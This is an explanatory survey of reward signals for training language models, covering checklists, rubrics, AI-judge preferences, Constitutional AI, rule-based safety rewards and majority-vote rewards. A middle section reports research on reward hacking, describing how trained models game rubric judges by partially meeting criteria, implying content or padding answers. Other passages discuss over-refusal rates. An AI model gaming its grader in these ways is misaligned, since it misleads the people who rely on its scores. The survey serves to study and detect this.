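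Another request is for a sentence containing the word "dense". Two good sentences passed the program's check and got nearly equal scores from the checklist judge, 97.3 and 96.6. Skywork, a reward model with 27 billion parameters, gave them 33.1 and 8.0. Large gaps between equally good answers are a problem because DPO trains the model away from the lower-scoring one.

Viswanathan and colleagues train only on the 40% of pairs whose answers differ most on at least one checklist item, which would probably exclude the two "dense" sentences. They use the higher-scoring answer in each pair as the chosen one for DPO. Selecting pairs by total score instead made almost no difference, but discarding 90% of the pairs made the trained model much worse.

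### Checklists against reward models and plain judges

To compare rewards, the team trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with DPO on the same requests in each run but changed how it labelled the pairs. Skywork labelled them in one run, and ArmoRM, a smaller reward model, in another. In a third run, which used the UltraFeedback method, the 72-billion-parameter judge scored each answer from 1 to 5 on four fixed qualities, such as helpfulness and honesty. In the "plain judge" run, the same judge gave each answer an overall score without a checklist, again averaged over 25 samples.

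| Source of labels | IFEval, strict | InFoBench | FollowBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no further training | 72.5 | 78.1 | 71.4 | 51.3 | 33.5 |
| Skywork | 68.0 | 82.0 | 69.5 | 55.1 | 44.8 |
| ArmoRM | 70.2 | 83.5 | 70.4 | 50.8 | 37.6 |
| UltraFeedback | 69.1 | 80.0 | 72.6 | 52.8 | 33.7 |
| plain judge | 68.9 | 76.1 | 70.3 | 51.0 | 28.8 |
| checklist | 72.6 | 84.1 | 75.3 | 54.6 | 36.2 |

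The FollowBench column gives the hard satisfaction rate, the share of prompts on which the model meets every constraint, averaged over five levels of difficulty. UltraFeedback's 72.6 is doubtful because the paper's scores for the five levels average 70.1. On Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval, the judge compares the model's answers with GPT-4's.

Checklist feedback was the only method to help on all five benchmarks, though the strict IFEval score rose by only 0.1. The more lenient IFEval score, which ignores small differences in format, rose from 75.0 to 77.3. On FollowBench, the gain was largest at the hardest level, where the score rose from 54.4 to 61.8.

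The comparison with the plain judge is the best evidence for the checklist itself, since both runs used the same judge and number of samples. Adding the checklist raised scores by 8.0 points on InFoBench, 5.0 on FollowBench and 3.6 on Arena-Hard. InFoBench may favour a model trained with a checklist because it also grades answers item by item, but Arena-Hard does not grade this way. The gain did not come simply from having a larger model as the teacher, since the 7-billion-parameter model's Arena-Hard score fell to 32.6 when the team trained it to imitate the 72-billion-parameter model's answers.

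Few experiments compare a new reward with reward models under such similar conditions, and the results don't fully support the paper's title. Skywork, a reward model trained on preference data, did slightly better than the checklist on Arena-Hard and much better on AlpacaEval, though its AlpacaEval lead shrinks from 8.6 points to 4.4 after correcting for answer length. Checklists were better for meeting a user's constraints, and the best reward model was at least as good for general chat.

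Skywork and ArmoRM also predict people's choices better than the checklist score does. On RewardBench, which tests whether a grader picks the better of two answers, ArmoRM was right on 97.3% of reasoning pairs and 90.5% of safety pairs, compared with 88.5% and 71.4% for the checklist score. Yet training with ArmoRM did not teach models to follow constraints better than training with the checklist score did, which is consistent with Razin and colleagues' findings on accuracy and learning speed.

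Checklist training helped most with content constraints, which narrow the question itself. For example, a user might ask how recent economic data could affect interest rates and want the answer to consider inflation too. Checklist training raised the model's FollowBench score on these constraints from 60.0 to 66.4, while training on Skywork's labels lowered it to 52.8. Using only the programs or only the judge also lowered the score, to 59.2 and 55.2 respectively.

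How the checklists were written also mattered. Training on checklists drawn directly from the request gave the same InFoBench score, but only 72.8 on FollowBench and 69.5 on strict IFEval, three points below the untrained model. Viswanathan and colleagues suggest that an instruction-tuned model learns less from a list that mostly repeats the request.

According to Carnegie Mellon University's *qwen2.5 rlcf* model card, the trained model is equal to the original or slightly worse on other tasks, such as mathematics, and is less likely to refuse requests, whether safe or unsafe.

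### A base model, and answers from another model

Checklist feedback worked less well on Qwen2.5-7B, the base version of the same model.

| Training of the base model | InFoBench | FollowBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 74.8 | 38.8 | 19.6 | 8.9 |
| instruction tuning on WildChat | 79.5 | 55.8 | 8.8 | 9.4 |
| checklist | 80.5 | 51.7 | 19.4 | 11.2 |
| checklist without programs | not reported | 55.3 | 23.1 | 11.0 |

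The checklist run with programs scored four points below ordinary instruction tuning on FollowBench and made no difference on Arena-Hard. Removing the programs improved both scores, although the programs had helped the instruction-tuned model on FollowBench. Even after checklist training, the base model scored far below Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct without checklist training on FollowBench and both chat benchmarks. Checklist feedback therefore seems better suited to improving an instruction-tuned model than to replacing instruction tuning.

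Viswanathan and colleagues also report that checklist feedback improves two instruction-tuned models from other families, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and OLMo 2 7B Instruct. They trained both off-policy, on answers the models had not written themselves. In the main Qwen run, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote both answers in each pair, so each pair contrasted a better and a worse answer that the model was already fairly likely to give.

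Response pairs written by another model may not cover the mistakes made by the model being trained. If Llama often skips the second half of a two-part question and the model that wrote the pairs never does, the responses in each pair will differ in other ways, and none of the pairs will teach Llama to answer the second half. Llama might also improve just by picking up the other model's writing style, which has little to do with the checklist.

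Off-policy gains are useful to developers, who can reuse a set of graded pairs to train other models without paying for the grading again. But these gains are weaker evidence that the method generalizes than gains from a run in which Llama writes its own answers and the judge grades them.

### Rubrics for medicine and science

In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) used rubric scores as the reward for GRPO. They collected about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science questions with reference answers. GPT-4o used these answers to write the medical rubrics, and o3-mini used them to write the science rubrics. Each rubric had 7 to 20 criteria, which the two models labelled as essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid. During training, GPT-4o-mini graded 16 answers to each question.

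Gunjal and colleagues tried two ways of turning the rubric into a reward. In the explicit version, the judge marks each criterion as met or not, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met. Essential criteria have a weight of 1.0, pitfalls 0.9, important criteria 0.7 and optional ones 0.3. If a rubric has one essential, one important and one optional criterion, an answer that misses only the important one earns $(1.0+0.3)/2.0 = 0.65$. In the implicit version, the judge reads the whole rubric and gives a single score from 1 to 10.

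The implicit version did better overall. Compared with a judge that had neither a rubric nor a reference answer, it raised the score on HealthBench by up to 31% in relative terms. HealthBench is a set of 5,000 medical conversations, each with criteria written by physicians. The implicit version also raised accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, by 7%. A fixed list of general criteria, such as being concise and correct, did worse than criteria written for each question.

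A smaller experiment by Gunjal and colleagues separates the value of the rubric from that of the reference answer. They trained on 3,500 HealthBench conversations and tested on 1,000 others.

| How the judge graded answers in training | Without a reference answer | With a reference answer |
|---|---|---|
| one score from 1 to 10 | 23.9% | 31.7% |
| one score guided by a rubric | 32.0% | 35.9% |

In the lower row, the model that wrote the rubric had access to the reference answer. The rubric added 8.1 points without a reference answer and 4.2 with one. A rubric written without a reference did about as well as showing the judge the reference, so the rubric and the reference provide some of the same information.

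When trained on HealthBench's physician-written rubrics, the model scored 34.8%, about a point less than with the synthetic rubrics based on reference answers. That gap may well be chance, but the physicians' rubrics had no visible advantage here, even though physicians also wrote the test's criteria. Training the model to imitate expert answers gave only 20.4%, which suggests that expert answers are more useful for writing rubrics than as text to imitate.

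All these runs started from the base model Qwen2.5-7B, so they do not show how much an instruction-tuned model would gain from the same training. The models trained on rubrics did beat Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on both HealthBench and GPQA-Diamond.

Another weakness of the HealthBench results is that GPT-4o-mini graded the answers in both training and testing, so a model that had learnt to exploit the judge's mistakes would also have scored well. The gain on GPQA-Diamond is smaller but more trustworthy, because its multiple-choice questions have fixed correct answers.

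### Gains that only the training judge saw

Scale AI, which also produced *Rubrics as Rewards*, later measured how far a model can exploit such mistakes. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on medical and science rubrics from RubricHub, a collection of automatically written rubrics. In each field, they trained once with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and once with the stronger GPT-OSS-120B, keeping all other settings the same.

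At regular intervals, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 graded the model's answers against the same rubrics. Their grades did not affect the training. These judges can also be wrong, but they agreed with human experts about as well as experts agree with each other.

To measure reward hacking, Mahmoud and colleagues looked at the criteria that the training judge marked as failed at one checkpoint and as passed at the next, 25 steps later. Their exploitation rate is the share of these new passes, weighted by importance, that all three panel judges rejected. If the training judge newly passes ten equally important criteria and the whole panel rejects four of them, the rate is 40%. A criterion that only two panel judges reject does not count as exploitation, which keeps the estimate low.

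| Training judge | Field | Agreement with the panel's majority before training | Exploitation rate during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | medicine | 82.9% | rose from 39% to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini | science | 75.8% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | medicine | 92.1% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B | science | 92.1% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the reward kept rising, while the panel's score for the same answers rose much less and then levelled off. By the end of training, most of the apparent improvement in each 25-step interval was not real, according to the panel. The exploitation rate should rise somewhat as the model runs out of easy criteria, because the judge's random errors then make up more of the new passes. But the panel's scores also stopped improving, so random errors can't fully explain the rise.

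HealthBench scores followed the same pattern. The medical model trained with GPT-4o-mini as the judge peaked at 0.293 at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The one trained with GPT-OSS-120B was still improving at the last checkpoint, where it scored 0.316.

Larger models had the same problem. Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the medical run with GPT-4o-mini on the 14- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-Instruct. In both, the exploitation rate also began near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points. All three models belong to one family, so the experiment doesn't show whether other families have the same problem.

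Before training, GPT-4o-mini's mistakes were mostly passes for answers that should have failed. In science, 19.8% of its verdicts were passes that the panel rejected, and only 4.4% were failures that the panel would have passed. A model in training can exploit wrong passes because it earns reward for answers that don't deserve it.

### How answers earned credit they did not deserve

Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 undeserved passes and had GPT-5.4 describe the cause of each. In 36.0% of cases, the criterion had more than one requirement and the answer met only some of them. For example, a medical criterion might require an answer to warn against a drug in pregnancy and name an alternative, but the judge would pass an answer that gave only the warning. In 34.6%, the judge gave credit for something the answer only implied. In the remaining 29.4%, it accepted an answer that was on roughly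 the right subject but did not make the required point.

GPT-4o-mini gave about seven times as many undeserved passes as GPT-OSS-120B, but the mix of causes was nearly the same for both judges and changed little during training. Mahmoud and colleagues conclude that these are weaknesses of rubric grading in general, not of one judge.

Better-written rubrics might prevent some of the undeserved passes. In 32.9% of them, the criterion required two things and the answer provided only one. Splitting such a criterion into two items would make the omission easier to notice, which is one reason Viswanathan and colleagues wanted each checklist item to cover a single point.

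### Knowing when to stop without a panel

Three frontier models are expensive to run at every checkpoint. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore developed a measure that needs only the model in training. They show the model the question $x$ with its rubric $C$ and have it write ten answers. For each answer $o$, they compute the average log-probability per token, $\ell$, with and without the rubric in the prompt, and average the difference:

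$$\Delta = \text{mean}\big[\ell(o\mid x) - \ell(o\mid x,C)\big]$$

If a typical token has a probability of 0.5 with the rubric and 0.4 without it, $\Delta$ is $\ln(0.4/0.5)$, or −0.22. As the model learns to do what the rubric requires without seeing it, the two probabilities get closer and $\Delta$ moves towards zero.

In all four main runs, $\Delta$ rose and fell with the panel's score (correlations between 0.91 and 0.97). With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, $\Delta$ peaked in the middle of training, within 100 steps of the panel's peak, whereas the training reward was still rising at or near the end. A developer could use the peak in $\Delta$ to decide when to stop training. The pattern held at 14 and 32 billion parameters, but Mahmoud and colleagues ran each set-up only once, so they could not measure how much the timing of the peak varies between runs.

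### When the judge is right and the answer is worse

A stronger judge greatly reduced undeserved credit, but it did not make the answers better overall. Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare the medical model's answers before rubric training and after training with GPT-OSS-120B. The judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when they saw the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when they did not.

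The panel also rated the answers from 1 to 7 on separate qualities. Completeness improved by 1.07 points, but factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91. Overall quality fell less with the stronger training judge, GPT-OSS-120B, dropping 0.95 points in medicine and 0.31 in science, compared with 2.26 and 1.65 with GPT-4o-mini. Even the best of the four models, the science model trained with GPT-OSS-120B, won only 37.6% of comparisons with the original.

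This is probably because it is much easier to list what a good answer should contain than everything that could go wrong. In a sample of 500 questions, 90.2% of the rubrics' weight was on criteria that reward the presence of something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a kind of formatting. Only 8.6% was on criteria that require the judge to check that a claim is true or that something is absent. Training raised the share of presence criteria met from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of truth and absence criteria met fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%.

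A model can meet more presence criteria by writing more, and the answers did become much longer. The longer answers contained more factual claims, including more false ones. Mahmoud and colleagues point out that these are correlations. To show that the balance of the rubric causes the decline, someone would have to change the balance and train again.

These results also make HealthBench scores harder to interpret. Presence criteria account for 76.1% of HealthBench's weight, so a model can raise its score by making its answers more complete, even if judges who don't see the criteria prefer the shorter originals. Part of the gain Gunjal and colleagues report may have come about this way.

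Training on checklist feedback for WildChat requests had a different result, although it started from the same model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval judges, which don't see the checklists, rated the model higher after training. The gain on Arena-Hard was 3.3 points, or 5.6 when the scoring corrected for style. One possible reason is that Viswanathan and colleagues added an item to every checklist that penalises irrelevant material and has the maximum weight. Another is that they trained with DPO on a fixed set of the original model's answers. Under GRPO, the model keeps generating new answers, so it has many more chances to produce ones that the judge wrongly rewards. The experiments also used different subjects and rubrics, so they can't show which of these differences explains the better result.

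## AI preferences in place of human ones

An AI judge can also replace human annotators in choosing the better of two answers. In 2023, Google found that people liked a small model trained on an AI judge's choices about as much as one trained on human choices, and that the model trained on AI choices gave harmless answers more often. But Google tested only one model family. In 2024, other researchers compared models from four developers and found that the models learnt at least as much from imitating answers written by the judge as from its choices.

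### From a choice to a label

The judge receives the request, two answers marked A and B, and an instruction about what to look for. The developer reads the probabilities the judge gives "A" and "B" as its next token and rescales them to add up to 1. If the original probabilities are 0.45 and 0.15, the label is 0.75 for A and 0.25 for B.

To offset the judge's position bias, the developer can ask the judge twice, reversing the order of the answers the second time, and average the results. An answer that gets 0.8 when it comes first and 0.4 when it comes second is labeled 0.6.

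When a person picks A, the label is simply 1. A judge's label $p$ can lie anywhere between 0 and 1, so the reward model's loss becomes

$$-p\log\sigma(d)-(1-p)\log\sigma(-d), \qquad d = r(x,A)-r(x,B)$$

The loss is lowest when $\sigma(d)=p$, where $p$ is the label and $d$ is the gap between the two scores, so the target gap is $d=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. A label of 0.6 gives a target gap of 0.41, and a label of 0.99 gives 4.6. With a label of 1, a larger gap always lowers the loss. Labels near 0.5 therefore have less influence on the reward model than labels near 0 or 1. Reinforcement learning then uses the reward model in the same way as one trained on human labels.

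*A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) defines bias as any difference between the probability that an AI judge prefers an answer and the probability that people do. More labels from the same judge reduce random error but not this bias.

### Constitutional AI

The method goes back to *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), a paper from Anthropic, the developer of Claude. The researchers wanted to train a model to avoid harmful answers without any human labels of harm, so they wrote 16 principles instead. Under one of them, the AI judge chooses the response that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say".

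Bai and colleagues took a model already trained on human preferences to be helpful and gave it requests designed to draw out harmful answers, such as one for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi. The model criticised its answer according to a randomly chosen principle and rewrote it, and went through this process four times. The researchers then trained a pretrained model on the rewritten answers and ordinary helpful ones.

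The resulting model then wrote two answers to each of 182,831 such requests, and another language model chose between them, again using a randomly chosen principle. Bai and colleagues used these AI labels in place of human ones for harmlessness, but used 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness. They trained a reward model on both sets and used it for reinforcement learning.

Using the judge's probabilities as labels worked much better than rounding them to 0 or 1. When the judge reasoned step by step before choosing, its probabilities were nearly always close to 0 or 1, so Bai and colleagues limited the labels to between 0.4 and 0.6. By the formula above, this limits the target gap between two scores to about 0.41. Without the limit, the trained model gave more extreme answers.

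Crowdworkers judged the 52-billion-parameter version of this model less harmful than equally helpful models trained only on human labels. However, the comparison is biased toward the AI labels. Bai and colleagues told the crowdworkers to prefer an answer that explains its objection over an evasive one if both are harmless. The annotators who produced the human harmlessness labels had no such instruction and probably rewarded evasive answers. Some of the advantage may therefore come from better instructions rather than from the AI judge.

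Too much training also made the model overly harsh, or led it to add phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of its answers to harmful requests. The harmlessness labels still reflected human preferences. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) points out that designers who choose fairly specific principles build some of their own preferences into them.

### The same training with human and AI labels

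In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) made the direct comparison between human and AI preferences that *Constitutional AI* lacked. They had PaLM 2 Large, a Google model, choose between pairs of answers from existing datasets that people had already judged. They then trained one reward model on the human choices and another on the AI choices, and used each to train a copy of PaLM 2 Extra-Small. Human evaluators compared the two trained models' answers with each other and with those of the model before reinforcement learning.

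| Task | AI labels preferred to starting model | Human labels preferred to starting model | AI labels preferred to human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising Reddit posts | 71% | 73% | 50% |
| Helpful conversation | 63% | 64% | 52% |

None of the differences between AI and human labels in the table is statistically significant. On a third task, avoiding harmful answers, training on AI labels did better than training on human labels by a statistically significant margin. Evaluators rated 88% of answers harmless after training on AI labels, compared with 76% after training on human labels and 64% for the starting model.

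Lee and colleagues made a controlled comparison of human and AI labels, which most experiments with other rewards lack, but they trained only the smallest PaLM 2 model and used narrow tasks. Training on either kind of label also made answers longer, which evaluators may like, though both trained models still beat the starting model after a correction for length. On a further dataset, neither kind of label brought a meaningful improvement after that correction. Combining human and AI labels did no better than using human labels alone.

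The size of the judge had a large effect on how often it agreed with people about summaries:

| Judge | Agreement with human choices |
|---|---|
| PaLM 2 Large | 78.0% |
| PaLM 2 Small | 73.8% |
| PaLM 2 Extra-Small | 62.7% |

People agree with each other on 73–77% of the comparisons in this dataset, so the largest judge seems to do as well as a person. However, Lee and colleagues tested the judges only on pairs where the annotator had been confident, which are probably easier to judge.

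The effect on the trained model was much smaller. Evaluators preferred the trained model's summaries to the starting model's 68% of the time with Extra-Small as the judge and 71% with Large, a difference that could be due to chance. Labels close to 0.5 have little influence on the reward model, so a weak judge may do limited damage if it is unsure when it is wrong. In a separate test of two sets of AI labels, however, the set that agreed more with people produced a significantly better model.

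Lee and colleagues also tried training without a reward model. The judge rated each answer from 1 to 10 during training, and the reward was based on the average of the ten possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge gave each one. With Extra-Small as the judge, evaluators preferred the resulting summaries over those from the version with a reward model 60% of the time. Unlike a reward model, the judge was not trained on the starting model's answers, so it should not become less reliable as the answers change.

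In helpful conversation, evaluators preferred the model trained on direct scores to the starting model 66% of the time. The starting model itself gave those scores, so the gain cannot have come from a stronger model's knowledge.

### Imitating the judge

Most AI feedback comes from a stronger model, which could instead write answers for the weaker one to imitate. In *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024) tested whether the preference step adds anything beyond this imitation. They used base models from the Llama, Mistral, Mixtral, Yi and DeepSeek families and about 46,000 requests from ShareGPT, a public collection of chatbot conversations whose answers come from GPT-3.5.

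Sharma and colleagues trained each model in different ways on the same requests. For AI feedback, they first trained the model to imitate a teacher model's answers to 10% of the requests. For the other 90%, GPT-4 chose between the model's own answer and one from the teacher, and the researchers trained the model on these choices with DPO.

| Answers to imitate | AI preferences | Result |
|---|---|---|
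| GPT-3.5, all requests | none | baseline |
| GPT-3.5, 10% of requests | GPT-4, other 90% | large gains over the baseline on most models, but small on Llama 7B |
| GPT-4, all requests | none | equal to or better than the row above on every model |
| GPT-4, 10% of requests | GPT-4, other 90% | little or no better than imitating GPT-4 throughout |

The gains over the baseline sometimes exceeded 10 percentage points on AlpacaEval, which here measures how often a judge prefers the model's answer to an older GPT-3 model's. Sharma and colleagues found the same pattern with Claude as both judge and teacher. They conclude that AI feedback had mostly compensated for weak GPT-3.5 answers in the instruction-tuning data.

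This is strong evidence because the test was biased towards AI feedback. The same model, with the same prompt, labelled the training pairs and graded the final answers, yet models trained without its preferences scored at least as well as models trained on them.

One reason may be that preference training can only strengthen what a model already writes. The formula behind DPO, rearranged, gives the best possible model under a drift penalty of strength $\beta$:

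$$\pi(y)\propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

Suppose an excellent answer has a reward 0.4 higher than a mediocre one but starts out 10,000 times less likely, and $\beta$ is 0.1. Training multiplies the excellent answer's relative probability by $e^4$, or about 55, so it is still about 180 times less likely. Imitating a teacher that often writes the excellent answer avoids the problem. Sharma and colleagues got this result in a simulation with 100 possible answers, where the teacher's answers were typically around the 80th percentile of quality and the student's around the 40th.

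But this cannot be the whole explanation. The preference step still added little in the last row of the table, where good answers were available because every pair included an answer from GPT-4.

To find out why Llama 7B gained so little, the team swapped its preference data with Mistral 7B's. The table gives both models' AlpacaEval scores after training.

| Trained model | Pairs with Llama 7B's answers | Pairs with Mistral 7B's answers |
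|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B | 45.0 | 47.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 68.5 | 71.1 |

The source of the pairs changed the score by only 2.6 points, which could be chance, so the quality of Llama 7B's own answers does not seem to explain its poor result. Sharma and colleagues suspect that its pretraining limits what it can learn from preferences. These are final scores, though, so some of Mistral's lead will have existed before the preference step.

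None of these runs used human preferences, and Sharma and colleagues warn against applying the result to training that does. People find it easier to compare two answers than to write one, whereas a language model may need less computation to write an answer than to read and compare a pair.

Imitation may also be the wrong choice for a model that is already well tuned, as it was for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in the checklist experiment. Sharma and colleagues, by contrast, started from base models, which had more to gain from good examples.

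### Rules about when to refuse

The instructions given to annotators limit the quality of human labels. When OpenAI asked annotators to rank answers to requests about self-harm, some favoured answers that gave a US hotline number, which is no use to people elsewhere. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, therefore wrote detailed rules and had a language model check each answer against them. For example, an answer to a request for criminal advice should briefly apologise and refuse, without criticising the user. Other rules penalise refusing safe requests.

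The grader estimates the probability $\phi_i$ that each statement about an answer is true, such as "the response contains a short apology". The total reward is

$$R = R_{\text{rm}} + \sum_i w_i\,\phi_i$$

Here $R_{\text{rm}}$ comes from a reward model trained on human preferences about helpfulness. To set the weights $w_i$, Mu and colleagues generated good and bad answers to each prompt and adjusted the weights until the total reward ranked the answers as the rules required. With about 20 features for each type of response, fitting the weights takes a few minutes on a laptop.

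The rules replaced most of the human labelling for safety but none of it for helpfulness. Mu and colleagues labelled 518 answers by hand to improve the grader's prompts. For comparison, they trained another model on roughly 27,000 human safety ratings, which covered four answers to each of about 6,700 prompts.

Researchers on the team then rated answers without knowing which model had written them. The last column comes from an automatic test on unsafe requests from WildChat.

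| Safety training | Answers without unsafe content | Safe requests not refused | Combined score (F1) | Safe answers to unsafe WildChat requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 | 69.3% |
| human labels | 100% | 84.7% | 91.7 | 99.8% |
| AI-graded rules | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 | 96.0% |

The F1 score, which combines the first two columns, is lower for human labels than for no safety training, but only 70 of the 353 prompts in that test called for a refusal. On WildChat, the model without safety training gave unsafe answers to almost a third of the requests. The rules reduced this to 4%, and human labels to 0.2%. A developer who cares most about preventing unsafe answers might still choose human labels.

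The human-labelled model's 15% over-refusal rate came partly from its data. An earlier version refused every safe request in the test because too few of its training comparisons showed such a refusal as the worse answer. Mu and colleagues added more of these comparisons by hand before the final comparison of models. The rules are less prone to this problem because the grader penalises an over-refusal whenever one occurs during training. Adding the rules to the reward model trained on human safety labels also cut over-refusals by 16 percentage points.

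With weaker graders, the trained model stayed about as safe but refused more safe requests. The largest grader checked individual statements with 93.6% accuracy, and the three smaller ones with 74.8%, 68.1% and 43.8%. Mu and colleagues saw similar trade-offs when training two sizes of model, one of which had taken about 0.5% as much computation to train as the other. Both were OpenAI models, so the result is not evidence about other families.

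### Later work on current models

It is hard to find studies from 2025 and 2026 that again compare AI and human labels on several current model families. Recent overviews still rely on Lee and colleagues. A statistical review from 2026, also titled *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, cites their work for the claim that AI labels can match human ones on summaries and dialogue. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites it for the weaker claim that AI feedback is competitive "in some settings".

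Zhang (2025), in *Constitution or Collapse?*, repeated Constitutional AI on Llama 3-8B, using DPO. Attacks succeeded 40.8% less often, but helpfulness fell by 9.8%, and the final model showed signs of collapse, which Zhang attributes to the poor quality of the text that small models write for their own training. *How Effective Is Constitutional AI in Small LLMs?* (2025) tested self-critique in several small models. It reduced harm most consistently in those based on Llama. Neither result shows how training on human labels would have performed on the same models.

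How the developer prompts the judge model also matters with newer models. *Direct Advantage Regression* (2025) compared two ways of using Llama 3.1 405B as a judge.

| Task | Agreement with people when scoring each answer separately | Agreement when choosing between two |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 79.3% | 72.8% |
| Helpfulness | 74.3% | 68.1% |
| Harmlessness | 81.6% | 60.3% |

The right-hand column averages the results for both orders of the answers, so a judge that always picked the first answer would score 50%. Scoring each answer separately avoids this position bias, which may be another reason direct scoring worked well for Lee and colleagues.

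People can also correct the judge where it is most likely to be wrong. *RLTHF* (2025) trains a reward model on AI labels, uses the distribution of the model's scores to select examples for human annotators, and repeats the process with the corrected labels. Models trained on the resulting data did better than models trained on fully human-labelled data. Lee and colleagues had found no benefit from combining AI and human labels, but they did not choose the human labels to correct the judge's mistakes.

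## A model's own agreement or confidence as the reward

Rewards based on votes among a model's own answers, or on its confidence in them, often raise mathematics scores at first. With long training on many questions, however, the model usually becomes confident in wrong answers and its scores fall. Results for instruction-tuned models conflict. Voting improved models from four developers in one team's experiments, but rewarding confidence made a small Qwen model steadily worse in another's.

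### Three rewards and their formulas

Test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL) trains a model on the questions of a test, without their answers. Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, had the model write 64 answers to each question and treated the most common final result, $\hat a$, as correct. An answer with final result $a_i$ earns

$$r_i = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } a_i = \hat a\\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

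They trained on 32 of the 64 answers with GRPO, and took new votes as the model changed.

Zhao and others introduced self-certainty in 2025 as the reward for a method called Intuitor. At each position $t$ of an answer $y$, the model gives every token $v$ in its vocabulary a probability $\pi_t(v)$. Self-certainty measures how far these probabilities are from a uniform distribution over all $V$ tokens:

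$$r_{\text{cert}}(y) = \frac{1}{|y|}\sum_t \frac{1}{V}\sum_v \log\frac{1/V}{\pi_t(v)}$$

A third reward favours low entropy:

$$r_{\text{ent}}(y) = \frac{1}{|y|}\sum_t \sum_v \pi_t(v)\log \pi_t(v)$$

This is zero if the model is certain of every token and negative otherwise. A variant, trajectory-level entropy, uses only the average log-probability of the tokens the model actually wrote. With a vocabulary of four tokens, a single position would earn:

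| Probabilities | Self-certainty | Entropy reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0 | −1.39 |
| 0.70, 0.10, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.43 | −0.94 |
| 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 2.08 | −0.17 |

Both rewards rise as the model concentrates its probability on one token.

### When the majority is right and when it is wrong

Suppose the correct result is 12 and the model writes eight answers.

| Final results | Majority | Advantage of majority answers | Advantage of the others | Rewards that are correct |
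|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 five times, 9, 15, 20 | 12 | +0.77 | −1.29 | 8 of 8 |
| 15 four times, 12 twice, 9, 20 | 15 | +1 | −1 | 2 of 8 |
| 15 twice, 3, 7, 9, 20, 24, 31 | 15 | +1.73 | −0.58 | 6 of 8 |

If most of the model's sampled answers are 12, the correct answer, majority voting gives the same rewards as a verifier would. If four answers are 15 and only two are 12, training makes the wrong answer more likely and the correct one less likely.

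He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, worked out what happens when this repeats. If the majority result has probability $p$ and the drift penalty has strength $\beta$, an ideal update changes $p$ to

$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta} + 1 - p}$$

Suppose the model answers 15 with probability 0.5 and 12 with probability 0.25. With $\beta = 1$, three ideal updates raise 15 to 95% and lower 12 to about 2%. The formula has no term for correctness, so a correct majority answer would grow in the same way. Real updates change the probabilities less, but He and colleagues prove that if the majority answer never changes, the model ends up giving that answer every time.

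*Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that on complex problems the most common answer may reflect a systematic bias. Some newer methods therefore don't reward every majority answer. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) rewards one only if the majority is strong, and also uses negative labels to rule out answers. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds a check with tools, which can reject a wrong majority answer but loses the advantage of needing no outside check.

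Zuo and colleagues argue that wrong majorities do less harm than one might expect. When a model's wrong answers differ from one another, as in the last row of the table, most of them don't match the majority answer and still correctly get a reward of 0. On AIME 2024, the majority answer was initially correct for only 37% of questions, yet 92% of the rewards were correct.

The 92% figure overstates how good the reward is. In the last row, a verifier would have given all eight answers 0, and GRPO would have left the model unchanged. Voting gives six of the eight answers the correct reward but still pushes the model towards the wrong answer, 15. The gains more likely come from questions where the vote is right, and from what the model learns on those questions carrying over to others.

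Some evidence suggests that learning carries over from one problem to another. On AMC questions, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's average score after TTRL was more than 20 points above its majority-vote score before training. It could not have passed that score just by learning to give its original majority answers. He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on single problems with a confidence reward, and its answer to the training problem changed between right and wrong in only 3 of 25 cases. But training on any one of six problems where its most confident answers were mostly wrong corrected its answers to two other problems.

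### TTRL on ten models, and the defenders' results

Shao and colleagues tried TTRL on the ten models from their spurious-rewards experiment. Up to 100 steps of training clearly improved the Qwen models but, with few exceptions, did not improve the Llama or OLMo models.

These scores are not comparable with those for the majority-vote reward in the main experiment, because TTRL trains on the test questions and updates the labels as the model changes. The main experiment used a much larger set of separate questions and labelled them once, before training, so a wrong label could not gain votes later. Its majority-vote reward did help Llama3.1-8B-Instruct, and Lambert writes in Interconnects that majority voting may be a valid signal for models such as Llama, depending on how reliable the model is.

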